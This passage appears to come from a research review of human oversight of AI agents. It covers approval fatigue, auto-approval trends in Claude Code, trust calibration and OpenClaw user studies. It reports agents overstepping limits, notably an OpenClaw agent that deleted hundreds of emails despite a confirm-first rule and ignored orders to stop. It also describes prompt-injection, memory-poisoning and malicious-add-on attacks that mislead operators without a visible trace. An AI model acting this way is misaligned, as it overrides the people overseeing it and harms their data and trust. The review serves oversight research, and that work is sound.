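Some threats were much harder to recognise than others. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting the whole disk, but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, such as reading stored passwords for a cloud service. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs whatever script the project stores under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. Players could see the script in the agent's history just above the request.

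Players also blocked a lot of legitimate work. They refused a routine command to clear old build files 45% of the time, and a command to use an internal source for software packages 59% of the time. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Operators told to be more suspicious would probably catch more threats, but at this rate of false alarms they might soon turn the requests off.

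### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic's testers had little reason to protect the code in the experiment, because it wasn't theirs. People probably take more care with their own systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer who goes back to checking each action by hand when an agent touches production infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," the engineer says. This account shows that the engineer is willing to check, but not how many problems the checks catch.

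Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. However, users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

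People reviewing code for real projects also seem to become less thorough. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' contributions to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

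Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than justified trust does, mainly because the people who approved more also commented less. This argument is weak because better code would also need fewer comments, and the researchers didn't directly measure whether the agents' code had improved. Even the later approval rate, from reviewers who had finished code in front of them and often a stake in the project, is far below the 97% for Claude Code's requests.

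Anthropic also sells the product that did well in its experiment, and the results supported a change it was about to make. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that automated review still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims, especially those about prompt injection.

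*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) independently supports the finding that people approve things they shouldn't. In its experiment, people had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under participants' own rules. But this doesn't test Anthropic's 89% figure. In the company's earlier, less favourable results, automated review missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic acknowledged then that automated review was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The comparison between automated review and typical testers doesn't show how a careful expert would have done.

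The comparison's most serious gap is that it counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that automated review wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' work, but it does not report how often the testers wrongly blocked actions.

With the illustrative values from the review example, automated review would prevent about $1,500 more in expected losses over 1,000 actions than the average tester, and would wrongly block about four safe actions. Even if testers never blocked a safe action, each wrongful block would have to cost about $377 to cancel the advantage. But if only one action in 100,000 were harmful, that break-even cost would be less than $4, or about four minutes of a developer's time. The case for automated review therefore depends partly on how common dangerous actions are in the operator's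 own work. Customer data doesn't settle this yet. One company in Vorwerck's account found that automated review had blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

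## How trust and oversight change with experience

Suppose the shop's developer has approved forty commands for import repairs and none has done any damage. The next request seems less useful than the first but takes just as long to answer, so the developer eventually turns requests off. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, not for each kind of work. When the developer turns requests off because import repairs have gone well, the agent therefore also stops asking about everything else it does in that session or project.

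### What the usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude Code usage records to trace how trust and oversight change with experience. It compared two habits at different levels of experience among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, measuring experience by the number of sessions each person had completed.

- *Full auto-approve*: people with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.
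- *Interruptions*: people with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

Anthropic attributes the higher interruption rate among experienced users to a change in how they supervise. New users who approve each action can correct the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt it. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate almost doubled but more than nine turns in ten still ran without interruption.

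Longer turns may also explain part of the rise in interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that a novice's prompt set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. If turns lengthened that much with experience, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only a rough check, because a model judged people's expertise at the task from the transcript, and someone can be an expert at a task but new to Claude Code.

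In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The published list of reasons isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include stopping a dangerous action. This suggests that people mostly interrupt to steer the work. They have almost no chance of stopping a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second, though they can stop an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach.

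### How much monitoring takes place

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its work was broken. Most of the oversight in these logs therefore came after the agent had stopped. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step had been to finish its plan, so some interruptions were also responses to a proposal.

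People who leave an agent alone may be counting on it to ask when it is unsure. In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Their users may differ from Anthropic's, but an operator would be unwise to assume that an agent has no problems because it hasn't asked a question.

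People look selectively even when they can examine everything an agent has done. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes interviews with users of a tool that displays an agent's actions in detail. They usually began with a question and inspected only the relevant part of the record, while some cared mainly about the final result. This can work well for a known problem, but it offers little protection against one that nobody suspects.

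Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on a software analytics company's own data, classed a turn as lightly supervised if the person was active for no more than 30% of it. This applied to 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest 0.1%. However, the measure depends on activity the software can record, so it may not distinguish someone who is reading silently from someone who is away.

Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether developers who give agents more freedom make up for it with closer review or more safeguards. They compared the autonomy developers allowed in 11 activities with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who allowed more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. Autonomy was not significantly related to the use of a safeguard in any of 110 comparisons.

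These results are evidence against the idea that experienced users have found an equally protective substitute for approval. They don't refute it, because the correlations were modest and were based on self-reports. The developers who skimmed requests might also have been the ones who watched the output closely, which Wu and colleagues leave for future studies to examine.

### Other explanations for the rise

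Fatigue could account for much of the increase in auto-approval. In describing how it built automated review, Anthropic said that users avoid repeated approval requests by using a sandbox or a setting that turns all requests off. People who catch few dangerous commands early in a session, and fewer later, lose little protection by turning requests off. It is harder to see why fatigue would make users interrupt the agent more often. But an operator can be tired of requests and still interested in the work, so the same person may auto-approve out of fatigue and continue to monitor the agent.

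Another possibility is that individual users hardly change, but cautious or dissatisfied ones leave. In a group of 100 new users, for example, 20 might always use full auto-approve and 80 might never use it. If 50 of those 80 leave and everyone else stays, the share of users on full auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

Selection alone probably doesn't explain the real figures, but it almost certainly affected the sample. Only about five months passed between 19 September and the study's publication, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged roughly five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

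Anthropic's June study offers indirect support. People rated as novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Someone who gives up on a session may still keep using the product, though repeated failures presumably make quitting more likely. SWE-chat can't show whether they do, because it omits sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely.

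Experienced users may also take on harder work, which would need more correction. Anthropic acknowledges this in a footnote, and its February data show that people interrupt more on complex tasks. The June study estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average value rose 27% between October and April. This trend is across all users, so it doesn't show that any one person moved to harder tasks.

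SWE-chat gives some reason to doubt that more ambitious use automatically brings more interruptions. The share of sessions in which agents wrote almost all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months, while the interruption rate stayed fairly stable. But a steady influx of new users could hide a rise in interruptions by experienced users.

Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so auto-approval could become common only as people found and changed the setting. Some may have wanted auto-approval from the first day.

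None of these explanations excludes the others. Separating them would take data that link each person's settings, interruptions and tasks over time:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | People still catch harmful actions after turning requests off | Harmless test errors placed in the same users' sessions before and after the change |
| Fatigue | People turn requests off sooner if they receive more of them | An experiment that varies the number of requests at random |
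| Departure | Individual habits change little, and cautious users leave sooner | Records of every user from the first session, including those who leave |
| Harder tasks | Experienced and new users interrupt equally often on equally difficult work | Interruption rates for matched tasks, counted per action |

Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions, so it could do much of this work. Until someone does, the February figures are good evidence that experienced users auto-approve more, but weak evidence that they would notice a harmful action.

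### What the June 2026 figures add

According to Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or stopped requests for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with checks switched off. These figures can't simply extend the February trend, because they measure different things.

The 62% is the share of people who had ever taken either step, so it includes both someone who once stopped requests for a harmless command that lists files and someone who turns off every check every day. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users can affect it a lot. It also falls between the February rates for new and experienced users, as expected from a mix of the two, so it doesn't show that auto-approval had become more common since then.

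Both figures miss some users who have given up step-by-step approval. A user may start a session with approval requests on and turn them off later, or work under standing rules so broad that few commands trigger a request.

### When trust moves from one task to another

Calibrated trust is hardest to maintain when the task changes. Suppose the shop's agent has repaired 50 imports and made one mistake. The developer now lets it answer suppliers' emails and expects a similar error rate, or about 4 mistakes in 200 replies. But the replies depend on unwritten agreements, and the agent makes 20 mistakes. These are also harder to undo, because the developer could restore a damaged price table from a backup but can't take back an email promising a supplier the wrong payment date.

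The record on imports shows that the agent can follow this developer's instructions and read the shop's files, but it provides almost no evidence of how the agent handles unwritten agreements. A calibrated developer would let the agent write drafts first and count the errors. This takes longer than people might expect, because even 50 faultless drafts would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of almost 6%.

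Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how people's expectations of an AI carry over from one task to another. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks, in varying order. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for checking grammar, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

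People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher than others' at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 to 4 points higher. Higher estimates made participants more likely to let the AI answer.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of expectations between tasks as the rational standard. This seems too strict, because someone who knows nothing about an AI's travel planning can reasonably learn a little about it from the AI's other work. The danger is that an operator will treat that weak evidence as enough to grant access. The experiment involved individual answers with small payments at stake, so it shows how expectations carry over between tasks but not how readily people would give an agent access to their mailbox.

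An agent's good record at a task can mislead people too if the setting changes. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her real email after it had handled a "toy" inbox well for weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that she had told it to confirm before acting. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. Yue said the earlier success had made her overconfident. The trial had shown that the agent could tidy a test inbox, but not that it would follow the confirmation rule on her real email, or that she could stop it if it didn't.

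### Trusting too little

Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, can lead people to avoid using an agent, or to spend hours approving actions that carry almost no risk. It might persist partly because people revise their estimates too little. Biswas and colleagues found that when the evidence justified changing an estimate by 10 points, participants changed it by only about 5. Someone who started out too sceptical or too optimistic about an agent would therefore be slow to correct that view.

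Anthropic argues in its February study that undertrust is widespread. It describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares two figures:

- METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.
- Only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

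The two figures aren't directly comparable, as Anthropic acknowledges, because METR's measures how long a person would need and the other measures how long the agent runs. An agent might take 40 minutes to finish work that would take a person five hours, in which case the short turn wouldn't be evidence of a lack of trust. Most jobs are also short. And an operator who won't leave an agent alone with a task it fails half the time may be trusting it the right amount.

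Anthropic's experience with its own staff is more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests that people could intervene less without getting worse results. But these users worked for the company that built the agent, and better models may have improved the results whatever the users did.

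Capability estimates have since risen. Baumann and colleagues cite an estimate of 12 hours, again at a 50% success rate, while in their data one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted at least 55 minutes. The gap between capability and use may well have widened. However, they also found that only 59% of agent-produced code survived into users' commits. Code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. The two groups probably worked on different things, so the agents may not have caused the whole difference. Still, operators who see such results have reason to keep checking agents' work.

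People may also withhold work or access from an agent for reasons that have little to do with its ability. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem or practise a skill. Of those who gave usable answers about what would make them grant more autonomy, 66% mentioned reliability and 59% wanted to be able to limit, observe or undo the agent's actions. Better backups make actions easier to undo, so they might justify wider access without any change in trust.

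### After automated review became the default

Until August 2026, Claude Code users received approval requests by default. They had to choose to turn them off, so doing so was at least some evidence of trust, fatigue or both. On 14 August, Anthropic began making automated review the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set a different one. Users who keep this default receive few requests, so the lack of requests is much weaker evidence of trust or fatigue.

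Later usage figures need to distinguish automated review from full auto-approve. Counting both as "sessions without manual approval" would make trust appear to rise suddenly when only a setting had changed. If new users begin with automated review, the difference between them and experienced users could also shrink without either group trusting the agent more. A fall in full auto-approve would not necessarily mean that trust had fallen, because people who only wanted to avoid approval requests could do so without switching off every check.

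Users on those plans now usually have to choose manual approval, so those who keep it may be unusually careful. The requests have also changed, because automated review returns a session to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in total. People in those sessions see requests after something has looked risky, so their approval rate would not be comparable with the 97% that Anthropic reported for ordinary requests.

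The change switched many people to the new default without their choosing it, while Enterprise customers initially kept the old one. Researchers could compare how often the same users interrupted the agent before and after the switch, with Enterprise users as a control group, to see whether people begin to monitor an agent more closely when the requests stop.

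## Fear, frustration and regret in access decisions

People who install a personal agent on their own computer have to choose what it can access, and their feelings about it may influence that choice. A frightened user might isolate the agent or refuse to connect it to anything important. A frustrated user might switch off the controls that keep interrupting, and someone who regrets what an agent did might give it less access next time. These effects are plausible but hard to prove, because people who feel differently about an agent usually differ in other ways too, such as how much they know about security.

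Much of the evidence concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. It runs on the user's machine, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can read files, run commands and send email.

### Fear and the limits people set at installation

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to April 2026. A language model labelled the value at stake in each post, such as privacy or affordability, and whether the user's experience had met it. Such labels need checking against human judgement. In 44,767 of the posts, the model also identified an outcome that the user attributed to the agent.

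| Outcome the post described | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Task effectiveness | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Work of supervising | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Risk exposure | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Part of the contrast between effectiveness and risk follows from the definitions. A post counted as risk exposure if it reported or clearly anticipated harm to the user's data, systems or legal compliance, and people who describe harm rarely describe a satisfied value in the same post. The 10.7% therefore doesn't mean that OpenClaw failed nine in ten users on security. Each post also had only one outcome, so the percentages compare different posts and probably different people.

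When these users described their worries, they mostly talked about access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another ran OpenClaw on LightSail, Amazon's server rental service, "to avoid it having access to my files". A third planned to use only models running on their own hardware for internal material. Limits set this way stay in place even after the worry fades.

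The LightSail user gave a reason for the choice, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but this is only one post. Ma and colleagues read 20 excerpts for each of the two most common outcomes in that group to see how people described the access they gave OpenClaw, so the pattern is based on about 40 excerpts. They also didn't measure fear, and people can take precautions without being afraid.

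Knowledge may matter as much as fear. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes James Wilson, a technology editor at the security news show Risky Business, who isn't comfortable running such agents without safeguards like a virtual machine and an isolated network. Wilson thinks many people just install them on their laptops. Someone with Wilson's background knows what could go wrong and how to isolate an agent, but an equally worried beginner may think the only options are to refuse the agent or to run it without safeguards and hope nothing goes wrong.

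Isolating an agent on a separate server keeps it away from the files on a user's laptop, but not from an email account the user has connected to it. One user in the study by Ma and colleagues warned that OpenClaw's default settings accepted connections from any network, so anyone who found the server's address could control the agent. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester cited by Krebs on Security, found hundreds of exposed control panels that let outsiders read every password and key the agent used. A nervous user who moves OpenClaw from a laptop behind a home router to a public server could therefore protect their files but make their passwords easier to steal.

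### From perceived risk to a weaker intention to use the agent

Fear might also lead people to give up an agent. In *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, Du (2026) surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw and fitted a statistical model in which beliefs lead to feelings and feelings lead to intentions. Respondents who saw more risk, worried more about privacy or found the agent harder to understand reported more distrust, and those with more distrust had a weaker intention to keep using it.

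The links in the model are standardised coefficients. Each is the number of standard deviations by which one measure differs when another is one standard deviation higher and the model's other predictors stay the same. Perceived risk (0.28), privacy concern (0.24) and opacity (0.19) predicted greater distrust. Distrust predicted lower intention (−0.22), and a favourable attitude predicted higher intention (0.49).

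These effects are small. Intention averaged 3.90 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.70, so a respondent with one standard deviation more distrust would score about 0.15 points lower. One standard deviation more perceived risk would correspond, through distrust, to a score about 0.04 points lower (0.28 × −0.22, or about −0.06 standard deviations). Liking the agent was more than twice as strongly related to intention as distrusting it.

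Du's model assumes the direction of each link. Each person answered only once, so the same data could arise if people lost interest in OpenClaw first and then came to see it as risky and opaque. The survey also excluded anyone who had never used the agent, including people whose fear had kept them away, which may have made the link between fear and refusal look weaker than it is. Intending to use an agent is also different from deciding what it can access, since a worried respondent might fully intend to keep using OpenClaw but run it inside a virtual machine.

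### What users fear and what goes wrong

Fear is most useful when directed at likely or serious problems. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students about their concerns before they used OpenClaw. Fifteen worried about security and unintended actions, 14 about the privacy of their files or accounts, and 13 about accuracy.

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, provide something to compare these fears with. They examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 issues from OpenClaw's page on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, they identified 521 instances:

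| Weakness | Share of 521 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 35.3% | Weak sign-in checks, exposed control panels or permissions that are too broad |
| Exposure | 18.4% | Private chats, files or settings becoming visible |
| Injection | 16.7% | Outside content influencing what the agent does |
| Execution | 11.7% | Unsafe add-ons or other code running with the agent's privileges |
| Secrets | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
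| Network | 4.2% | Services that outsiders can reach |
| Resources | 3.5% | Runaway use of computing power or paid model access |
| Monitoring | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

The students' two leading worries fit the two largest categories well, but add-ons are easier to overlook. OpenClaw users can install "skills" that other people publish, and one Reddit report described developers installing a skill that secretly stole their cloud passwords. Someone who fears the agent will act on its own may still trust an add-on they picked themselves.

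However, the match is partly circular because 329 of the 521 instances came from Reddit, where people write about what already worries them. The other 192 came from GitHub issues, which usually contain more technical detail. The Reddit posts emphasised prompt injection, while the GitHub issues more often described software that failed to check its input properly. Akhond and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit each weakness, and a common weakness isn't necessarily the most harmful.

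Users also seem to react most to problems they can see. In the posts that Ma and colleagues analysed, complaints and comments about cost were almost seven times as common as those about risk exposure. Users find out about costs when the bill arrives, but there may be no sign that a password has leaked until someone uses it.

People who discuss OpenClaw's security mostly recommend limits set in advance. Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 suggestions from comments on the Reddit posts. Least privilege accounted for 27% and isolation for 17%, compared with 10% for human approval and other direct control. This agrees with how worried users described their own installations. However, people may not follow the advice they give, and both studies drew on Reddit in overlapping months.

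### Frustration with controls

One OpenClaw user asked how to stop their Mac Mini from requesting permission for things they had already told the agent to do. The repeated requests made them feel they had set it up wrong. This is Ma and colleagues' clearest example of frustration leading towards fewer controls, though it doesn't show whether the user turned the requests off.

Another user, who had at least as much reason to be annoyed, ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared. They kept a browser window open so that they could authorise each step by hand, so frustration evidently doesn't always lead people to remove a control.

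Among posts about reviewing and approving an agent's work, the user's experience had met the value at stake in 72.6% of those that described how well the task went, but in only 30.1% of those that described how the user felt. This is an association, and the figures don't show what users did to their settings afterwards. Someone could also turn off approval requests out of fatigue, without being annoyed.

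Users also give agents more access when they are pleased with them. One such user was arranging a phone number, a debit card and spending money for OpenClaw. Researchers who saw only the settings couldn't distinguish this user from someone who had granted the same access because they were sick of interruptions.

In the posts, users objected when the agent asked again about a step they had approved, or asked in a place where they couldn't answer. They were much happier with a single firm boundary. One user let the agent work freely on outgoing messages, with the rule that "nothing sends without a human". Removing duplicate requests would be a better response to users' irritation than turning off every request, which would also remove that protection.

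### Regret after an unseen email

Pochampally and colleagues had their 20 students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, always in the order shown below. The students used a test email account and made-up documents. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how well the task had gone, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
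|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without first showing it to the students. All 20 commented on this, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, which they define as regret that an agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even though it made no error.

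The comments suggest that poor output wasn't the main problem. One student thought the agent had done a good job with the information it had, but still found it risky to send the message unchecked. However, the email received the lowest rating for success, so its quality may have contributed. The students were also answering a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which would draw more comments about the missing preview than about clumsy wording.

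It is less clear that the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to draft *and send* an email, and one student acknowledged telling the agent to send it. That student still wanted a final check, in case they wanted to add or remove context. Telling an agent to send an email doesn't mean approving text one hasn't read. The schedule task was a clearer case of overreach, since the agent saved a file that nobody had requested, and eight students were surprised to find it.

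The same students rated every task, so something about the email task, rather than differences between people, caused the reaction. But the study doesn't show which feature was responsible. The email couldn't be unsent, another person would see it, the students hadn't read it, and the task always came second. The submission check had higher stakes, but the agent only recommended a file and left the student to act. Showing a preview of the email to a random half of the students would test how much not having read it mattered.

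The ratings also suggest that one bad surprise does not make people restrict an agent generally. On the next task, trust returned to 3.95 and the wish for approval fell to 2.50, so the discomfort seems to have been limited to the email. At the end, nine students said they would use OpenClaw only for low-risk personal tasks, seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks, and none ruled it out completely. These were only stated plans. Most of the students were also worried about unintended actions before they began, so the email may not have made them any more cautious.

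Nobody in the study later had to decide what a real agent could access. Ma and colleagues come closer to showing what people do after an agent disappoints them. Users whose agent repeatedly failed usually kept it and changed the model, the computer it ran on or the difficulty of the task. Most of these failures involved unfinished or unreliable work, though, and users might respond differently if an agent did something they never wanted.

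Who people blame may also affect their later decisions about access. Regret usually means wishing you had chosen differently, but the student who had told the agent to send the email thought the software should have had a guardrail. People who blame their own decision have more reason to reduce the agent's access than people who blame the software, who may wait for a better version instead.

### The deleted inbox

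Summer Yue, the alignment director at Meta whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email in February 2026, blamed herself, calling it a "rookie mistake", according to Fortune. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to take no action until she approved.

Yue's real inbox was much larger than the one she had tested the agent on. In an explanation quoted by Willison, she said that its size had triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation because the model can handle only a limited amount of text, and that her instruction was lost. The agent then began deleting old messages. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, she asked what it was doing and ordered it to stop three times, but it carried on. She eventually ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent, "like I was defusing a bomb".

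Her original instruction and her orders to stop had the same weakness, because both relied on the model acting on text in a conversation. If the agent had been given read-only access to the email account, it could not have deleted anything even if it lost the instruction. Putting the agent on a separate computer would not have helped, since the emails it deleted were in an account it could reach from anywhere.

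Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue's post had close to 10 million views and was discussed on the main stage at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. The OECD lists the case in a public database of AI incidents as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Much of the public reaction was alarm that this could happen to a safety specialist.

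Alarm doesn't necessarily change what people do. One commenter quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* wrote, "I'll stick to my supervised use of AI for now". That person was apparently already supervising their AI, so the incident confirmed an existing habit. Yue's case also doesn't show that regret leads to narrower access.

### Whether incidents lowered consumer trust

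A large survey might show whether such incidents affect the wider public. Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents* covers a 2026 consumer survey by Ping Identity, which sells software for managing identities and access. The published results give little support to the headline's claim that trust fell after security incidents.

The only fall the article reports is in the share of consumers who fully trust organisations to manage their identity data, from 17% in 2025 to 12% in 2026. This doesn't measure trust in agents. Someone might lose trust in organisations because of an ordinary data breach or a scam, without having heard of OpenClaw. The article attributes the fall to reports of AI "going rogue", but it doesn't compare people who had heard such reports with people who hadn't.

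Reports about OpenClaw may have added to the decline in consumer trust, but they can't have started it. Ping Identity's *With only 23% confident in spotting scams, consumers crave stronger security* (2025) appeared a month before OpenClaw's release and already described trust as eroding quickly. Most consumers in the survey were more concerned about the security of their personal data than they had been five years earlier.

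The mix of countries surveyed can also affect a global figure, because attitudes to AI vary by country. In the 2026 survey, 70% of consumers in India and 60% in Indonesia were open to letting AI make decisions independently. Ping Identity's *New study finds 89% of consumers are concerned about AI* (2024) used interviews from six countries, which did not include India or Indonesia. If the mix also changed between 2025 and 2026, the share of consumers who fully trust organisations could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

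The 2026 answers about agents also depend heavily on the question. In one question, 5% of consumers were comfortable with AI acting with their approval, and 3% with routine transactions that had no final approval. Yet 22% would refuse to let an agent make any financial transaction, and 42% would set a limit of $100 or less. The gap may arise because each person could pick only one level of autonomy in the first question. Another 56% chose low-stakes support and 29% chose recommendations, which brings the total to 93% and suggests a single-choice format. If so, the 5% doesn't measure how many people would tolerate an approved action.

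A survey by Okta, another identity company, had very different results. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) reports that 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI act for them, at least on routine or less important matters. For most uses, more than half were willing if they could approve or undo the action. The two surveys covered different populations and asked different questions, so the difference in results doesn't represent a change in trust.

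To test whether reading about an incident changes the permissions people set for an agent, researchers could show a report such as Yue's to a randomly chosen half of a group, then have everyone set the permissions. The agent would also need to be useful enough to tempt them. Biometric Update says consumers are particularly cautious about giving AI access to their email, but in the Indian results reported by CIOL's *Can Enterprises Trust AI Agents With Autonomous Access?*, 73% would let an agent read theirs if it saved them five hours a week.

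## When operators trust an agent that has been compromised

The shop's developer would probably refuse a stranger who emailed asking for the database password. But if the same request is hidden in a supplier's data and the import agent obeys it, the developer may see only a message saying that the import works again and that the supplier knows about the fault.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, use the term agent-mediated deception for attacks that corrupt an agent so that it misleads the person it works for. They argue that delegation makes people less suspicious because it leads them to ask whether the task is done, rather than whether something is safe, as they would when judging an unsolicited email.

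Operators who delegate work to an agent also see less evidence of an attack. A person who opens a phishing email can look at the sender's address and the odd wording, but an operator often sees only the agent's final answer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a competition in which attackers generally had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant of 13 models and 8.5% against the least resistant.

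Even a more suspicious operator would miss an attack that leaves no visible sign. Li and colleagues didn't test how much delegation itself matters, because all their participants worked with an agent. They could have tested this by telling half the participants that the same doctored result came from an unknown sender.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab (short for Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform on which people do realistic work with an agent while software records the session. They recruited 303 people online, of whom 89% had a degree and 51% used AI every day. Each participant completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or planning a trip. The researchers had corrupted the agent in every task, in one of three ways:

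- *Perception* is what the agent reads. In five scenarios, misleading content made the agent favour one job candidate, for example, or overstate a patient's depression.
- *Memory* is what the agent stores or carries over from earlier work. In one of three such scenarios, it put private health details into a flight booking.
- *Action* is what the agent does through its tools. In the only such scenario, a corrupted tool led it to overstate the price of a rival taxi service.

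Attackers can reach real agents in similar ways. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks through hidden instructions in web pages, poisoned long-term memory and malicious add-ons.

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 97.0% | People who trusted AI at least moderately to complete tasks accurately |
| Confidence | 75.3% | People who felt sure they could spot problems in AI output |
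| Perception of an attack | 8.6% | "Yes" or "unsure" when asked if anything seemed unusual or questionable |
| Correct identification | 2.7% | Perceived attacks whose workings the person also described correctly |

The last two figures come from participants whose only warning was a disclaimer at the start. Someone who found a cover letter oddly worded would count as perceiving the attack. To count as identifying it, they would also have to explain that hidden content had altered the letter. Operators can protect themselves without that explanation, because a vague doubt can be enough to make them stop and check.

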